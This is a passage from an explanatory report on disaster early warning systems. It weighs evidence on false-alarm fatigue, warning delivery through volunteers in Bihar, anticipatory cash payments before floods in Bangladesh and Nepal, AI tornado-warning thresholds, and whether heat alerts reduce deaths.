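A warning that comes in the wrong language or on a device the recipient doesn't own is a failure of delivery, which belongs to the second view. Vulnerability theory adds that the same people tend to miss out each time. Tata Trusts' *Household-Level Flood Loss Assessment 2024* (2026), a survey of 2,290 households after floods in the Indian state of Bihar, found that early warnings, relief and compensation reached people unevenly. *Valuing the economic impact of river floods and early flood warning* reports that most households on the Jamuna floodplain in Bangladesh received no early warning, and that news there travels through informal networks that outsiders find hard to reach.

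Being unable to read warnings is one of the easier constraints to remove. About half of Alam's respondents could not read or write, so a text message would not have helped them. But Bangladesh also warns people through volunteers with flags and megaphones, mosque announcements, and a phone line that plays recorded warnings to anyone who calls.

People may be unable to act on a heat warning if they can't afford to cool their homes. During a week of extreme heat in June 2021, 619 people died of heat in British Columbia, although Canadian forecasters had predicted it and issued alerts. *Extreme Heat and Human Mortality* (2022), the provincial coroners service's review of the deaths, found that 98% of the victims died indoors, about two thirds were 70 or older, and more than half lived alone. Most had no adequate cooling at home. The usual advice to stay inside and keep cool is little help in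 a flat that is hotter than the street. The review also found that the public response lagged behind the heat alerts, so some of these deaths fit the third view as well.

### How a better forecast can widen a gap

Imagine another town of 1,000 people, half better off and half poor. Everyone who has a forecast in time also gets the warning and believes it. Among them, 80% of the better-off residents can act on the warning, but only 20% of the poor residents can. The table compares two improvements.

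| | Better-off people protected (of 500) | Poorer people protected (of 500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in time for half the town | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Forecast in time for everyone | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Forecast for half, plus buses that let 60% of poorer residents act | 200 | 150 | 350 |

The perfect forecast doubles the number protected in each group, and nobody is worse off. But poorer residents were 1.5 times as likely as better-off ones to be left in danger before it (450 against 300), and they are four times as likely after it (400 against 100). The forecast is the better choice if the town counts everyone protected, while the buses are better if it counts only poorer residents. If the town can afford just one, it has to decide how much weight to give each group's safety, which can't be determined from an accuracy score.

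There is some evidence that this happens. Shrader and colleagues found that the benefit of accurate temperature forecasts varied by race and air conditioning, which fits the pattern in the table, but they studied only one country and one kind of forecast. To show a widening gap directly, researchers would have to follow richer and poorer groups as forecasts improved, and separate the forecasts' effect from everything else that changed. The gap could be even wider between countries, because poor countries also have less accurate forecasts.

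How successful a warning appears also depends on what researchers count as harm. In Bihar, households with more assets often lost more money in the floods, while marginalised ones took longer to recover and got by in ways that damaged their future livelihoods. If researchers counted only financial losses, a warning that let richer households save their belongings might look more successful than one that helped marginalised households.

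### The reply from Bangladesh

Bangladesh is evidence against the idea that warnings mainly help people with options. Its coast is one of the poorest in the world, yet the death tolls of its worst cyclones fell from hundreds of thousands in 1970 to a few thousand in 2007. Surveys that Alam collected suggest that fewer than 1% of people evacuated in 1970, about 30% in 1991 and 41% in 2007, though the samples differed too much to give a precise trend.

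Along with warnings, the country has volunteers who walk people to safety, and it went from 44 cyclone shelters in 1970 to about 2,500 in 2018. Over three decades, the average distance to a shelter fell from 4 kilometres to about 1. The government also built raised platforms for livestock, but families seldom used those far from their villages. Shelters with space for animals worked better. The share of Alam's respondents living in brick or partly brick houses rose from 3% to 17% by the time of the interviews.

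This fits the fourth view, because Bangladesh gave people places to shelter as well as warnings. But it also counts against a fatalistic reading of vulnerability theory, in which deaths will fall only when poverty does. The households in Alam's sample had an average of six or seven members and an income of about $120 a month. They were still poor, yet far fewer people like them were dying in cyclones than before.

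Women have been protected less than men. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* reports that women made up 93% of the dead in 1991 and almost 83% in 2007. Many delayed leaving because they were expected by custom to stay indoors, keep apart from men outside the family, and look after children and older relatives. Some of the people Alam interviewed had experienced or heard of harassment in crowded shelters, and others worried about women's privacy there. A separate room with a lock may matter more to a woman deciding whether to go than another day of warning.

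## Do false alarms wear out trust?

People who hold the four views can usually explain the same disaster in their own terms, but they cannot avoid disagreeing about false alarms, because whether false alarms wear out trust changes what an authority should do. If people start to ignore warnings after a few false ones, more accurate forecasts also make people more likely to believe warnings and act on them, and the Kerr County officials who were afraid to "cry wolf" had a reasonable concern. If false alarms do little harm, officials should warn earlier and more often, and holding back leads to needless deaths.

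### The cry-wolf hypothesis

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz hypothesized that each false alarm lowers people's trust in the warning system, so fewer of them take protective action the next time. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, reports that Breznitz also described a social harm, since people who responded can feel foolish for having believed the warning. These effects depend on people noticing that an alarm was false, remembering it and trusting the next warning less because of it.

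American tornado warnings are a good test because so many are false alarms. In a presentation to state emergency managers, the Weather Service's Ken Graham (2026) counted 3,014 warnings in 2025. The false alarm ratio has been close to the agency's 71% target in recent years, so about 2,100 of those warnings were probably false alarms.

Forecasters' worry about crying wolf may already have left people with less warning of tornadoes. After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, forecasters seem to have demanded stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The false alarm ratio improved slightly, but more tornadoes struck without a warning and lead times shrank. Bewley and colleagues, drawing on research by Harold Brooks and James Correia, could not confirm the cause. If false alarms do not wear out trust, the change had very little benefit.

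### Deaths, phone calls and surveys

Most older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no cry-wolf effect. The first strong evidence for one came from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with higher and lower false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's intensity and the warning's lead time. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. False alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

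This evidence has the advantage of not relying on people to remember or predict their own behaviour. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and an area can have many false alarms and many deaths without one causing the other. In the Southeast, for example, tornadoes are often weak and brief, which makes warnings harder to get right, and many people live in mobile homes, which makes tornadoes deadlier. A regression can adjust for such differences only if the researchers measured them.

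In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by phone about what they had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, each time within about a month of the event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. They estimated that if 60% of people take some protective action in one county, about 55% would in a similar county whose ratio is ten percentage points higher. The effect on sheltering was larger. If 60% shelter and the rest do nothing, a ratio ten percentage points higher would reduce the share sheltering to about 48%.

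Most respondents seemed unaware of how common false alarms were where they lived. Asked to rate the local frequency from one to ten, 65% answered one or two, although the official false alarm ratio in most of these areas was above 50%. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, a county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' ratings, and the ratings did not predict who acted. This fits poorly with Breznitz's mechanism, in which people lose trust because they notice the errors. Trainor and colleagues suggest that false alarms might influence people who can't accurately report how common they are, but they ask readers to treat the result with caution.

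In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. Those perceptions partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes that respondents had actually experienced. The errors included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so a forecaster who warns less often to protect the agency's credibility will miss more tornadoes and may lose trust that way.

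The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which reports four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39%, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in their county predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

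That last result may arise because people who go to the basement every time are likely to notice how often nothing happens, so acting on warnings may cause people to perceive false alarms. Respondents also described mixed reactions to false alarms. They felt more relief and gratitude afterward than during the warning, and no more anger, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings. But 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do, and they may not have time for that before a tornado arrives.

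### Why the researchers disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team counted as a response. Ripberger and colleagues measured intentions, which take little effort to state. Lim and colleagues asked about real alerts, but respondents could have been recalling ones from long ago. Trainor and colleagues' study deserves the most weight on this point because they asked about a specific recent warning, although only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part and 31% of those who did were over 65.

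The study is much weaker on differences between counties. All 804 people lived in one of 17 counties, so it has only 17 false alarm ratios to compare. The counties ranged from Riley in Kansas, which had just had a violent tornado, to Denver, where the warning was a false alarm, but the model did not include how threatening each storm was. If counties with high false alarm ratios happened to get weaker storms, people there may have had good reason not to take shelter. Lim and colleagues had respondents from twelve entire states, so one unusual storm could not distort their result as easily.

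The two results are also closer than they sound. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the smallest effect in Trainor and colleagues' statistical range is a fall from 60% of people acting to about 58% for each ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio. The most pessimistic end of Lim and colleagues' range is also about 58%. So a small cry-wolf effect would just about fit both datasets, while a large one would fit only the first.

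A warning that the Weather Service counts as correct can still seem like a false alarm to most people who receive it. The Service counts a warning as correct if a tornado occurs anywhere in the warned area during the warned period. Suppose that 30% of warnings are correct, and that each of those tornadoes comes close enough to matter to one resident in ten. For the average resident, 97% of warnings would then bring no tornado close enough to matter. If forecasters made a huge improvement and 40% of warnings were correct, that figure would drop only to 96%, a difference residents would not notice.

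Residents may also count fewer warnings as false alarms than the official definition does. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that didn't work out, while 35% described it as a warning without good grounds, and a few of those thought forecasters were lying. A family that spends twenty minutes in the basement while a storm brings down trees may call that a near miss and be glad of the warning. This could be why people's estimates are so much lower than the official ratios, and it means that studies using perceived ratios and those using actual ratios were measuring almost unrelated things.

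The evidence suggests that false alarms have a real but modest effect for tornadoes. It is less informative about evacuations, which disrupt a family's life far more than a trip to the basement. One encouraging finding comes from Bangladesh, where the older coastal residents Alam interviewed came to trust official warnings more over decades that included some needless evacuations.

### Switching the phone off

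Most of these data were collected before alerts for every kind of emergency were routinely sent to every phone. People who tire of phone alerts can turn them off for good, which they can't do with a siren.

The research organisation RAND surveyed more than 80,000 Americans after a national alert test in October 2023, as described in its *Alerting the Nation* (2024). About 91% received the test, RAND's researchers told The Alerting Authority, a podcast for emergency managers. But an estimated 17.5% of adults had opted out of at least one type of alert, and in Texas 29.5% had, according to *The Silent Cell Broadcast Opt-Outs*, an article by Intersec, which sells alerting systems.

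Many of the Texans who opted out may still get flood warnings, because Americans can switch off some kinds of alert and keep others. Nobody can opt out of National Alerts, according to FEMA, the federal emergency agency. The most likely source of irritation is Amber Alerts, which ask the public to look out for abducted children. Their number tripled nationally between 2016 and 2024, and Texas sends more than a quarter of them, according to Hoodline's *Fed Up Texans Are Tuning Out Amber Alerts as Phones Keep Screaming* (2026). But data from one state can't prove that frequent alerts caused people to opt out.

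Amber Alerts are usually accurate, but the people who receive them can seldom help. *Opting Out* (Sutton and Wood, 2025) lists the frequency, relevance and content of alerts as causes of warning fatigue, and opting out as one of its consequences. Risques-Infos (2026), a French journal on major hazards, reports that some people questioned a September 2025 alert in Antibes about a rise in cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. The alert was accurate and within the official rules, but people may not have thought it worth an alarm. Better forecasts would not cure this kind of fatigue, but sending fewer alerts, and sending them to smaller areas, might.

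In February 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to let authorities send phone alerts without the loud signal. It expects the change to reduce opt-outs, according to TV Technology's *FCC Updates Wireless Emergency Alerts to Enable Silent Alerts*. This seems sensible for a boil-water notice, but a silent flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. would be useless to anyone asleep, so the benefit depends on officials choosing well which alerts to silence.

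Authorities could also explain their false alarms. Trainor and colleagues point out that the Weather Service has no mechanism for telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why. In an experiment reported in *Are we safe yet?* (2025), participants who got a follow-up message after an alert found the sender more credible and transparent. Mackie argues that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as readily the next time. Some of the harm blamed on false alarms may therefore come from failing to explain them.

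### Setting an AI system's threshold

When an AI system estimates the probability of a hazard, someone still has to choose the probability that triggers a warning. TORP, a machine-learning tool for American forecasters, estimates the chance that a storm is producing a tornado. In 2025 Holiday, Brooks and colleagues compared its estimates with the tornado warnings of 2018 and suggested a threshold of 30% to 40% as a guide for forecasters. If such a tool is calibrated and forecasters follow it, a 35% threshold will keep the false alarm ratio at or below 65% in the long run, because every warning has at least a 35% chance of being right.

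If false alarms did no lasting harm, the cost-loss ratio would be enough to set the warning threshold. With a cry-wolf effect, each false alarm also makes people less likely to act on the next real warning. The invented example below compares two thresholds over ten tornadoes, each with 100 people in its path, and assumes that 60% of people shelter when the false alarm ratio is 60%.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
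|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned of | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 9 | 36 |
| False alarm ratio | 60% | 80% |
| People protected if false alarms do no harm | 360 | 540 |
| With Trainor and colleagues' effect on any protective action | 360 | 451 |
| With their larger effect on sheltering | 360 | 324 |

The low threshold protects more people unless the cry-wolf effect is about as large as the biggest estimate. The table leaves out the trust that forecasters lose when they miss a tornado, and counting it would favour the low threshold further. Lim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning. That advice looks right for tornadoes, although Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures imply no gain from the low threshold.

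More warnings also take up people's time, even if nobody loses trust. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when each warning covered a whole county. In 2007 the Weather Service began to draw warnings around the storm instead, which the researchers expected to shrink the warned area by 70% to 75%. That change spares many people a needless alarm but may leave the official false alarm ratio unchanged, because the ratio is calculated from the number of warnings, not the number of people warned. A developer who tuned an AI system to improve the ratio could miss that warning fewer people at a time might be the most useful thing the system could do.

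### The study that would settle it

Lim and colleagues say the field needs studies that follow the same households through several years of warnings, but nobody has done one yet. The Weather Service collects no data on how the public responds. More surveys of the existing kind would not help much, because there are few places whose false alarm ratios differ for reasons unrelated to their storms, houses and people.

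The Weather Service could create those differences by lowering the warning threshold in a randomly chosen half of its 122 local offices for a few years and leaving it unchanged in the rest, so that nobody would get fewer warnings than now. Researchers would contact the same households within days of each warning and ask what they did. They would have to compare responses only for storms dangerous enough to trigger a warning under both thresholds. Otherwise, people in the low-threshold areas would seem to be losing trust when they were reacting sensibly to weaker threats.

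If those households responded to the dangerous storms as readily as the others did, that would be strong evidence against the cry-wolf hypothesis, at least for tornadoes. If they responded less, researchers could use the size of the drop to work out how many extra false alarms are worth accepting to detect one more tornado. Floods and hurricanes would need their own trials, since an unnecessary night in a shelter may discourage people more than an unnecessary half hour in the basement.

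## Studies that change one step and leave the forecast alone

Researchers have studied the effects of changing single steps in the warning chain, though nobody has yet randomly varied the threshold for tornado warnings. They compared people who had the same forecast, or days with the same weather, when something else differed, such as who passed on the warning, when aid money arrived, or whether an official alert went out. Each study has a comparison group, which an inquiry into a single disaster lacks, to show what would probably have happened otherwise.

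Improving any step is likely to help somebody, so a good result does not prove that the step is the limiting one. The size of the gain matters, and so does what the researchers measured, because a household can receive more alerts without being any safer.

### Volunteers in Bihar

Google's flood forecasting system uses machine learning to predict where rivers will flood, and sends alerts to Android phones in the area. In the Indian state of Bihar, few people at risk could receive these alerts. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports in its summary *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* that only about one in five people in a 2019 survey of 81 flooded villages used a smartphone.

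*Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (2019), by the economists Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande, describes a test of whether volunteers could reach the rest. A computer randomly divided 319 panchayats (local governments that usually cover two to five villages) into two groups. Google sent its phone alerts in both. In 160 panchayats, paid volunteers also spread each alert by loudspeaker, phone calls, text messages and home visits. The other 159 had no volunteers. Since both groups had the same AI forecast, any difference between them should come from the volunteers.

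The latest results are in *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), by the research organisation IDinsight. After the 2023 flood season, it surveyed 5,582 households for the trial. The table shows how households in panchayats with volunteers differed from the rest.

| | 2022 season | 2023 season |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts received per household | 2.40 (up 294%) | 3.52 (up 503%) |
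| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive an alert before the water came | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to say they trusted the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The percentages are large partly because the comparison group received so few alerts. Households without volunteers received an average of about 0.7 alerts in 2023, against about 4.2 for households with them. The share of households receiving any alert that year was 71% higher with volunteers. Since that share can't exceed 100%, at most 58% of households without volunteers received one. The phone alerts therefore missed at least two in five of these households, however good the forecast was.

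Receiving an alert does not guarantee that a household avoids harm, so the health and money results matter more. Households with volunteers spent 6,890 rupees (roughly $80) less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries. IDinsight gives these savings as 35.5% and 8.9%, and both percentages correspond to a base of about 19,400 rupees. They are probably both shares of total medical spending, which would make the combined saving about 44%.

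The researchers estimate that in a season of severe flooding, each dollar spent on the programme saves households $12 to $36 in medical costs. That is a very large effect for a few extra alerts a year. Some saving is plausible, because a family with a day's notice can store clean water and move before it has to wade out. But IDinsight calls the results early and gives no margins of error, and people may not remember accurately what they spent on treatment.

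The economic results are more modest. Among the worst-flooded households, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being, enough to move a typical household from the middle of the comparison group to about the 56th percentile. Households with volunteers were also less likely to draw on savings, mortgage assets, cut back on essentials or take out new loans.

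J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely than those without to take protective action before a flood. People on the riverbank can watch the water rise, so they probably learn less from a warning. Jogender Yadav, a Bihar farmer whose village flooded without warning in 2022, told the researchers, "The river herself tells us when she is coming." He got his cattle onto a government barge, but the flood destroyed the whole crop.

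The trial is the best evidence for the second view, at least for delivery. Volunteers got alerts to many more people in time and probably reduced their flood losses. The trial is also evidence that the forecast was worth delivering, since volunteers with a poor forecast would have spread false alarms. But it has not yet shown whether fewer people died. Jagnani and Pande's *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* lists that among its open questions, and IDinsight's results do not cover it.

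### Cash before the flood

One way to test the fourth view is to give some families money. In July 2020, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, sent 4,500 taka (enough for about two weeks' food) by mobile phone to 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh.

A randomised trial was impossible during the emergency, but an administrative accident created a comparison group. To save time, WFP paid through only one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile-money companies, bKash, so households on the same aid lists whose bKash accounts were inactive, blocked or wrongly recorded got nothing. For *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) held phone surveys 10 to 12 weeks later with 6,803 households that were due the money and 2,235 that missed out. On average, the cash arrived about a week before the flood peaked in the recipient's village.

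In the comparison group, 53% of households took some action before the flood, and the money raised that share by nearly 6 percentage points. The share that evacuated household members rose from 30% to about 33%, and the share that evacuated livestock rose from 17% to 21%. Three months later, 84% of the households due the money had given their children at least three meals the previous day, compared with 80% of the comparison group. Their life satisfaction was higher but still extremely low, at 2.4 on a scale of 0 to 10 compared with 2.0.

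The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey five months after the payment, 29% of the comparison group recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without eating, and the money cut that share by 62%. By the time of the survey, children in the two groups were eating about equally often.

The comparison is sound only if having a working bKash account was close to a matter of luck. Recipients were slightly better educated than non-recipients, and Pople and colleagues had no data on income or wealth from before the flood. The effects on meals and life satisfaction were similar among people with no schooling, which is reassuring, but the effects on preparation and losses were no longer statistically significant in that smaller group.

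It is also unclear whether households prepared more because they had money to spend or because an unexpected payment suggested that somebody expected a bad flood. Only 60% of the comparison group said they had received an early warning. Recipients were 5% more likely to report one, or about 3 percentage points. Even if every extra warning had led a household to act, those warnings would explain only about half of the extra preparation. But the payment could also have made people take a warning they already had more seriously, and this study can't measure that.

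The Bangladesh Red Crescent ran a smaller scheme with the same payment during the same flood. It paid 3,789 households between 1 and 4 July. Gros reports in *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?* that 27% of recipients evacuated adults after a warning, against 11% of similar households that received only the usual help after the flood. Recipients also lost 9% of their cows and calves, against 22% for the others. Nearly everyone in both groups had received a warning, so the difference in evacuation looks like good evidence that money lets people act on a warning.

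The two evaluations disagree about how much, though.

| | Red Crescent (Gros) | UN (Pople and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash arrived | Over two weeks before the river peaked | About a week before the local peak, on average |
| Households surveyed | 444 | 9,038 |
| Time from payment to survey | Nearly six months | 10 to 12 weeks |
| Evacuated, without cash | 11% (adults) | 30% (any member) |
| Evacuated, with cash | 27% (adults) | 33% (any member) |

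The Red Crescent study's effect of 16 percentage points and the UN study's effect of 3 are too far apart for chance to be the likely explanation. The extra week may have helped the Red Crescent's recipients. But more people evacuated without cash in the UN study than with cash in the Red Crescent study, which suggests that the surveys measured different behaviour or covered different kinds of place. The UN study's sample was about twenty times larger and its survey came sooner, so its smaller effect is the safer estimate. The Red Crescent evaluation also found no significant difference in evacuating children or protecting belongings, and recipients were more likely than the others to say the flood had kept them from working. Gros thinks the sum may have been too small, and that people may have forgotten details after six months.

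### The same money, weeks apart

Neither evaluation can show whether cash before a flood is better than the same cash afterwards. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial covering 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Within each country, every household got a warning and the same sum, and only the payment date differed.

In Nepal, the payment was $115. The early group received it a few days after the October 2022 flood peaked, and the late group waited about six weeks. In Bangladesh, the payment was $41. The early group received it two days before the July 2024 flood peaked, while one late group waited a month and another waited two. Only the Bangladesh trial therefore tested payment before the peak, and the Nepal trial tested fast relief after it.

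Within a few weeks of the flood, before the late groups received their money, households in the early group were eating slightly better. Their score on a standard diet index was 2.4% higher, and their score for skipping meals and similar ways of coping was 6.8% lower. They also reported less anxiety and depression (by 0.10 standard deviations) and more satisfaction with life (by 0.18). In Bangladesh, they had saved $3 more and borrowed $9 less.

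Of course people with cash are better off than people still waiting for it. But after the late group had been paid, its diet and mental health were about the same as the early group's. If early payment had simply moved the benefit forward, we would expect the late group to have pulled ahead by then.

Another possible explanation was that the benefits of early cash had faded and the late cash had done very little. The Bangladeshi group that waited two months for payment made it possible to check. Six weeks after the early payments, when that group had not yet been paid, the early households were still eating better, and the gap was about as large as at the first survey or larger. By the last survey, when everyone had been paid, no clear differences in diet or mental health remained.

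Christian and colleagues conclude that paying early is a pure gain, which seems right for food and mood. But their three surveys could have missed some benefits of paying late. In Nepal, for example, the late group was spending about $11 more on house repairs at the second survey, though the early group may have made its repairs before anyone asked about them.

The trial also left out the main risk of acting on a forecast, which is that the flood may not come. The researchers chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, and a severe flood followed in both countries. In practice, an agency that pays early will sometimes pay people who stay dry, while one that waits can see who needs help. Pople and colleagues point out that such a payment still goes to a poor household, so it is not wasted. This lowers the cost of a false alarm in the cost-loss ratio and justifies a low threshold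 for paying. A needless evacuation has no similar benefit.

These results support a limited version of the fourth view. Small sums helped families eat, worry less and, in 2020, prepare a little more. But $41 can't pay for a shelter or a stronger house, and most people who received cash in 2020 still did not evacuate. The trial is also relevant to the third view, because early payment depends on a trigger agreed in advance. After Bangladesh's severe flood of 2019, aid from the same UN fund took about 100 days to arrive.

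A larger trial could separate the effect of money from the effect of information. The Xylom, an American news site, reported that the charity GiveDirectly had planned one for 2026 among more than 100,000 families in northern Bangladesh. Some families would get $85 before a flood, some would get it afterwards, some would get only a warning, and some would get neither money nor a warning.

### A forecast and nothing else

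The best trial of what information can do without cash or volunteers was done with farmers. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) gave farmers in the Indian state of Telangana a forecast, about 40 days ahead, of when the monsoon would begin. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, and its method had been right 73% of the time in tests on the past fifty years.

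J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* summarises a trial in which researchers randomly chose 100 villages to get a monsoon forecast, 50 to get an offer of crop insurance and 100 to get neither. The trial covered 1,240 households. The forecast was for an average year, with the first rains between 11 and 19 June. Some farmers had expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others, so the same forecast was good news for some and bad news for others.

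| Farmers who had expected | Land planted | Profit, leaving out flooded farmers |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier monsoon (bad news) | Down 22% | Down $341 |
| About the forecast date | No change | No change |
| A later monsoon (good news) | Up 21% | Up $493 |

The profit figures are imprecise, but the farmers' planting decisions make sense given the forecasts. Farmers who got bad news risked less on a short season and seem to have put more effort into other businesses. Those who got good news planted more and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Across the whole group, food spending rose by 7% per person and an overall welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

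This is evidence for the second view, since fewer than one in ten farmers had been getting weather information from the government. It also counts somewhat against the fourth, because poor farmers changed their plans without being given any money. But they had nearly six weeks to do so and could adjust by planting one field more or less. A family expecting a flood tonight has far less time and can't make a partial adjustment like that. The trial also covers only one season, when the forecast was very accurate. Had it been wrong, the farmers who trusted it most would have lost the most.

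The profit figures leave out some farmers because severe flooding hit the area that season. Knowing when the rains would start did not protect crops from too much rain later. J-PAL says the findings helped inform government decisions to send such forecasts to more farmers, and in 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based forecasts to 38 million farmers.

### Heat alerts and deaths

Unlike the flood and farming studies so far, studies of heat alerts report on deaths, because heat kills enough people for a change to show up in ordinary death records.

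American forecasters issue a heat alert when they expect the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, to pass a threshold. Forecasts are sometimes a little off, so some days just below the threshold get an alert and some days just above it don't. *Evaluations of heat action plans for reducing the health impacts* explains that this creates a natural experiment, because researchers can compare about equally hot days with and without an alert.

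Weinberger and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality*, compared death rates on days with and without heat alerts in 20 American cities between 2001 and 2006. Death rates were 0.5% lower on days with an alert, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8% to a rise of 1.9%, so there was no detectable benefit. The exception was Philadelphia, where death rates were 4.4% lower, or about 45 fewer deaths a year. Philadelphia magazine's *Philly's Heat Warning System Saved 45 Lives Last Year* attributes this to the measures that an alert sets off in the city. That could be right, but even if alerts had no effect anywhere, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such result among 20 cities.

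Weinberger, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with Americans aged 65 and over in 2,817 counties from 2006 to 2016. They matched 92,029 alert days to equally hot days without an alert. Deaths were 0.5% higher on alert days, with an uncertainty range from a 0.3% fall to a 1.3% rise. Hospital admissions were 9% higher for heat stroke and 4% higher for dehydration and related disorders. The researchers suggest that alerts may have prompted more people to seek care.

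Alternatively, alert days may have been more dangerous in some way that the heat index missed, so the alerts could have saved lives without the comparison showing it. The matching also left out 45% of alert days. Those were probably the hottest, since nearly every extremely hot day gets an alert, leaving few equally hot days without one for comparison. The study therefore provides little evidence about the worst heatwaves, when an alert might matter most.

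The result is more disappointing for alerts because the forecast was usually hotter on days with an alert, which gave people a second reason to be careful. Shrader and colleagues found that forecasts that were too cool increased deaths, so deaths should have been higher on days without an alert. The effect they measured may be too small to show up on days close to the threshold.

Feldbusch, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the effectiveness of the heat health warning system in preventing mortality*, used a different method to study Germany's 15 largest cities. Germany began issuing heat alerts in 2005. The researchers trained an algorithm to identify the days from 1993 until then that would have had an alert if the system had existed. They checked whether the gap in deaths between alert days and other days had narrowed after 2005. Averaged over the cities, the gap had not changed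 (a relative risk of 1.00, with a range of 0.98 to 1.01).

Adjusting for the cities' population, density and parkland changed that to a 15% reduction. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the result depends heavily on a few city characteristics whose effects were estimated from only 15 cities. Feldbusch and colleagues note that German states and cities had no systematic arrangements for acting on the alerts, so an alert often told people it would be hot but triggered no other action.

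Results look better for heat plans that do more than issue alerts. These plans may also open cooled rooms, send people to check on those living alone and put hospitals on notice. *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe* (2025) compares heat deaths in 102 places in 14 countries before and after each adopted a plan, using data from 1990 to 2019. The plans were associated with 25% fewer deaths from extreme heat, or about 1.8 fewer a year per 100,000 people.

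The 25% is a share of the extra deaths caused by heat, while the American figures are changes in all deaths. Suppose a very hot day raises a city's deaths from 100 to 110. A plan that prevents a quarter of the extra ten brings the total to 107.5, a fall of 2.3%. The 2018 American study was not precise enough to detect a fall of that size, but the 2021 study was, and it found no sign of one.

The European result also has a weakness, because countries adopted plans while people were adapting to heat in other ways. The study adjusts for the long-term trend, but the benefit of any other change that coincided with the plans would still be attributed to them. Many older studies have weaker designs. *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems* (2025) counted 23 studies of whether heat warnings and plans improved health, and only four used an experiment or one of the stronger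 alternatives to one. Most of the others compared health before and after a system began.

Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the weak effect of alerts. *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization* (Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues, 2026) examined 443,106 visits to two emergency departments in San Diego. Visits for heat illness were 22% higher than expected during the milder kind of alert and 36% higher during the more serious kind. For 2012 to 2016, the study also compared correct alerts with false and missed ones, and the number of visits differed little between them. However, most of the patients lived on the mild coast, where few days are hot enough to test the alerts severely.

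The forecaster's job ends with the alert, but the heat studies suggest that on ordinary hot days alerts save few lives unless somebody then helps the people who can't cool themselves. This is evidence against the view that the main task is to get the alert out. The finding fits both the third view and the fourth, and the studies can't distinguish between them, because a city that sends a nurse to a hot flat is both acting on the forecast and supplying what the resident lacks.

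### Few deaths, slow rivers

These studies make it unlikely that forecast accuracy is always the limiting step. Volunteers, earlier payments and fuller heat plans all seem to have helped people while the forecast stayed the same. The effects on health, food and money are mostly modest, apart from the medical savings in Bihar. They also differ in kind, and nobody can rank those savings against an extra meal in Bangladesh, so the studies don't establish which step to improve next.

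To find the limiting step, researchers would have to change several steps among similar people and measure the same outcome each time. GiveDirectly's trial would come closest, since it compares a warning with a warning plus money, but it would not vary the quality of the forecast or the speed of official decisions. No trial has varied when officials order an evacuation, so the third view rests mainly on cases like Kerr County and Valencia, which have no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise.

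The flood studies provide almost no evidence about deaths. The 2020 floods in Bangladesh killed 257 of more than 5.5 million people affected. At that rate, about two people would have died in the households that Pople and colleagues surveyed. Evacuation is the nearest substitute measure, but a poor one if people leave for places that also flood.

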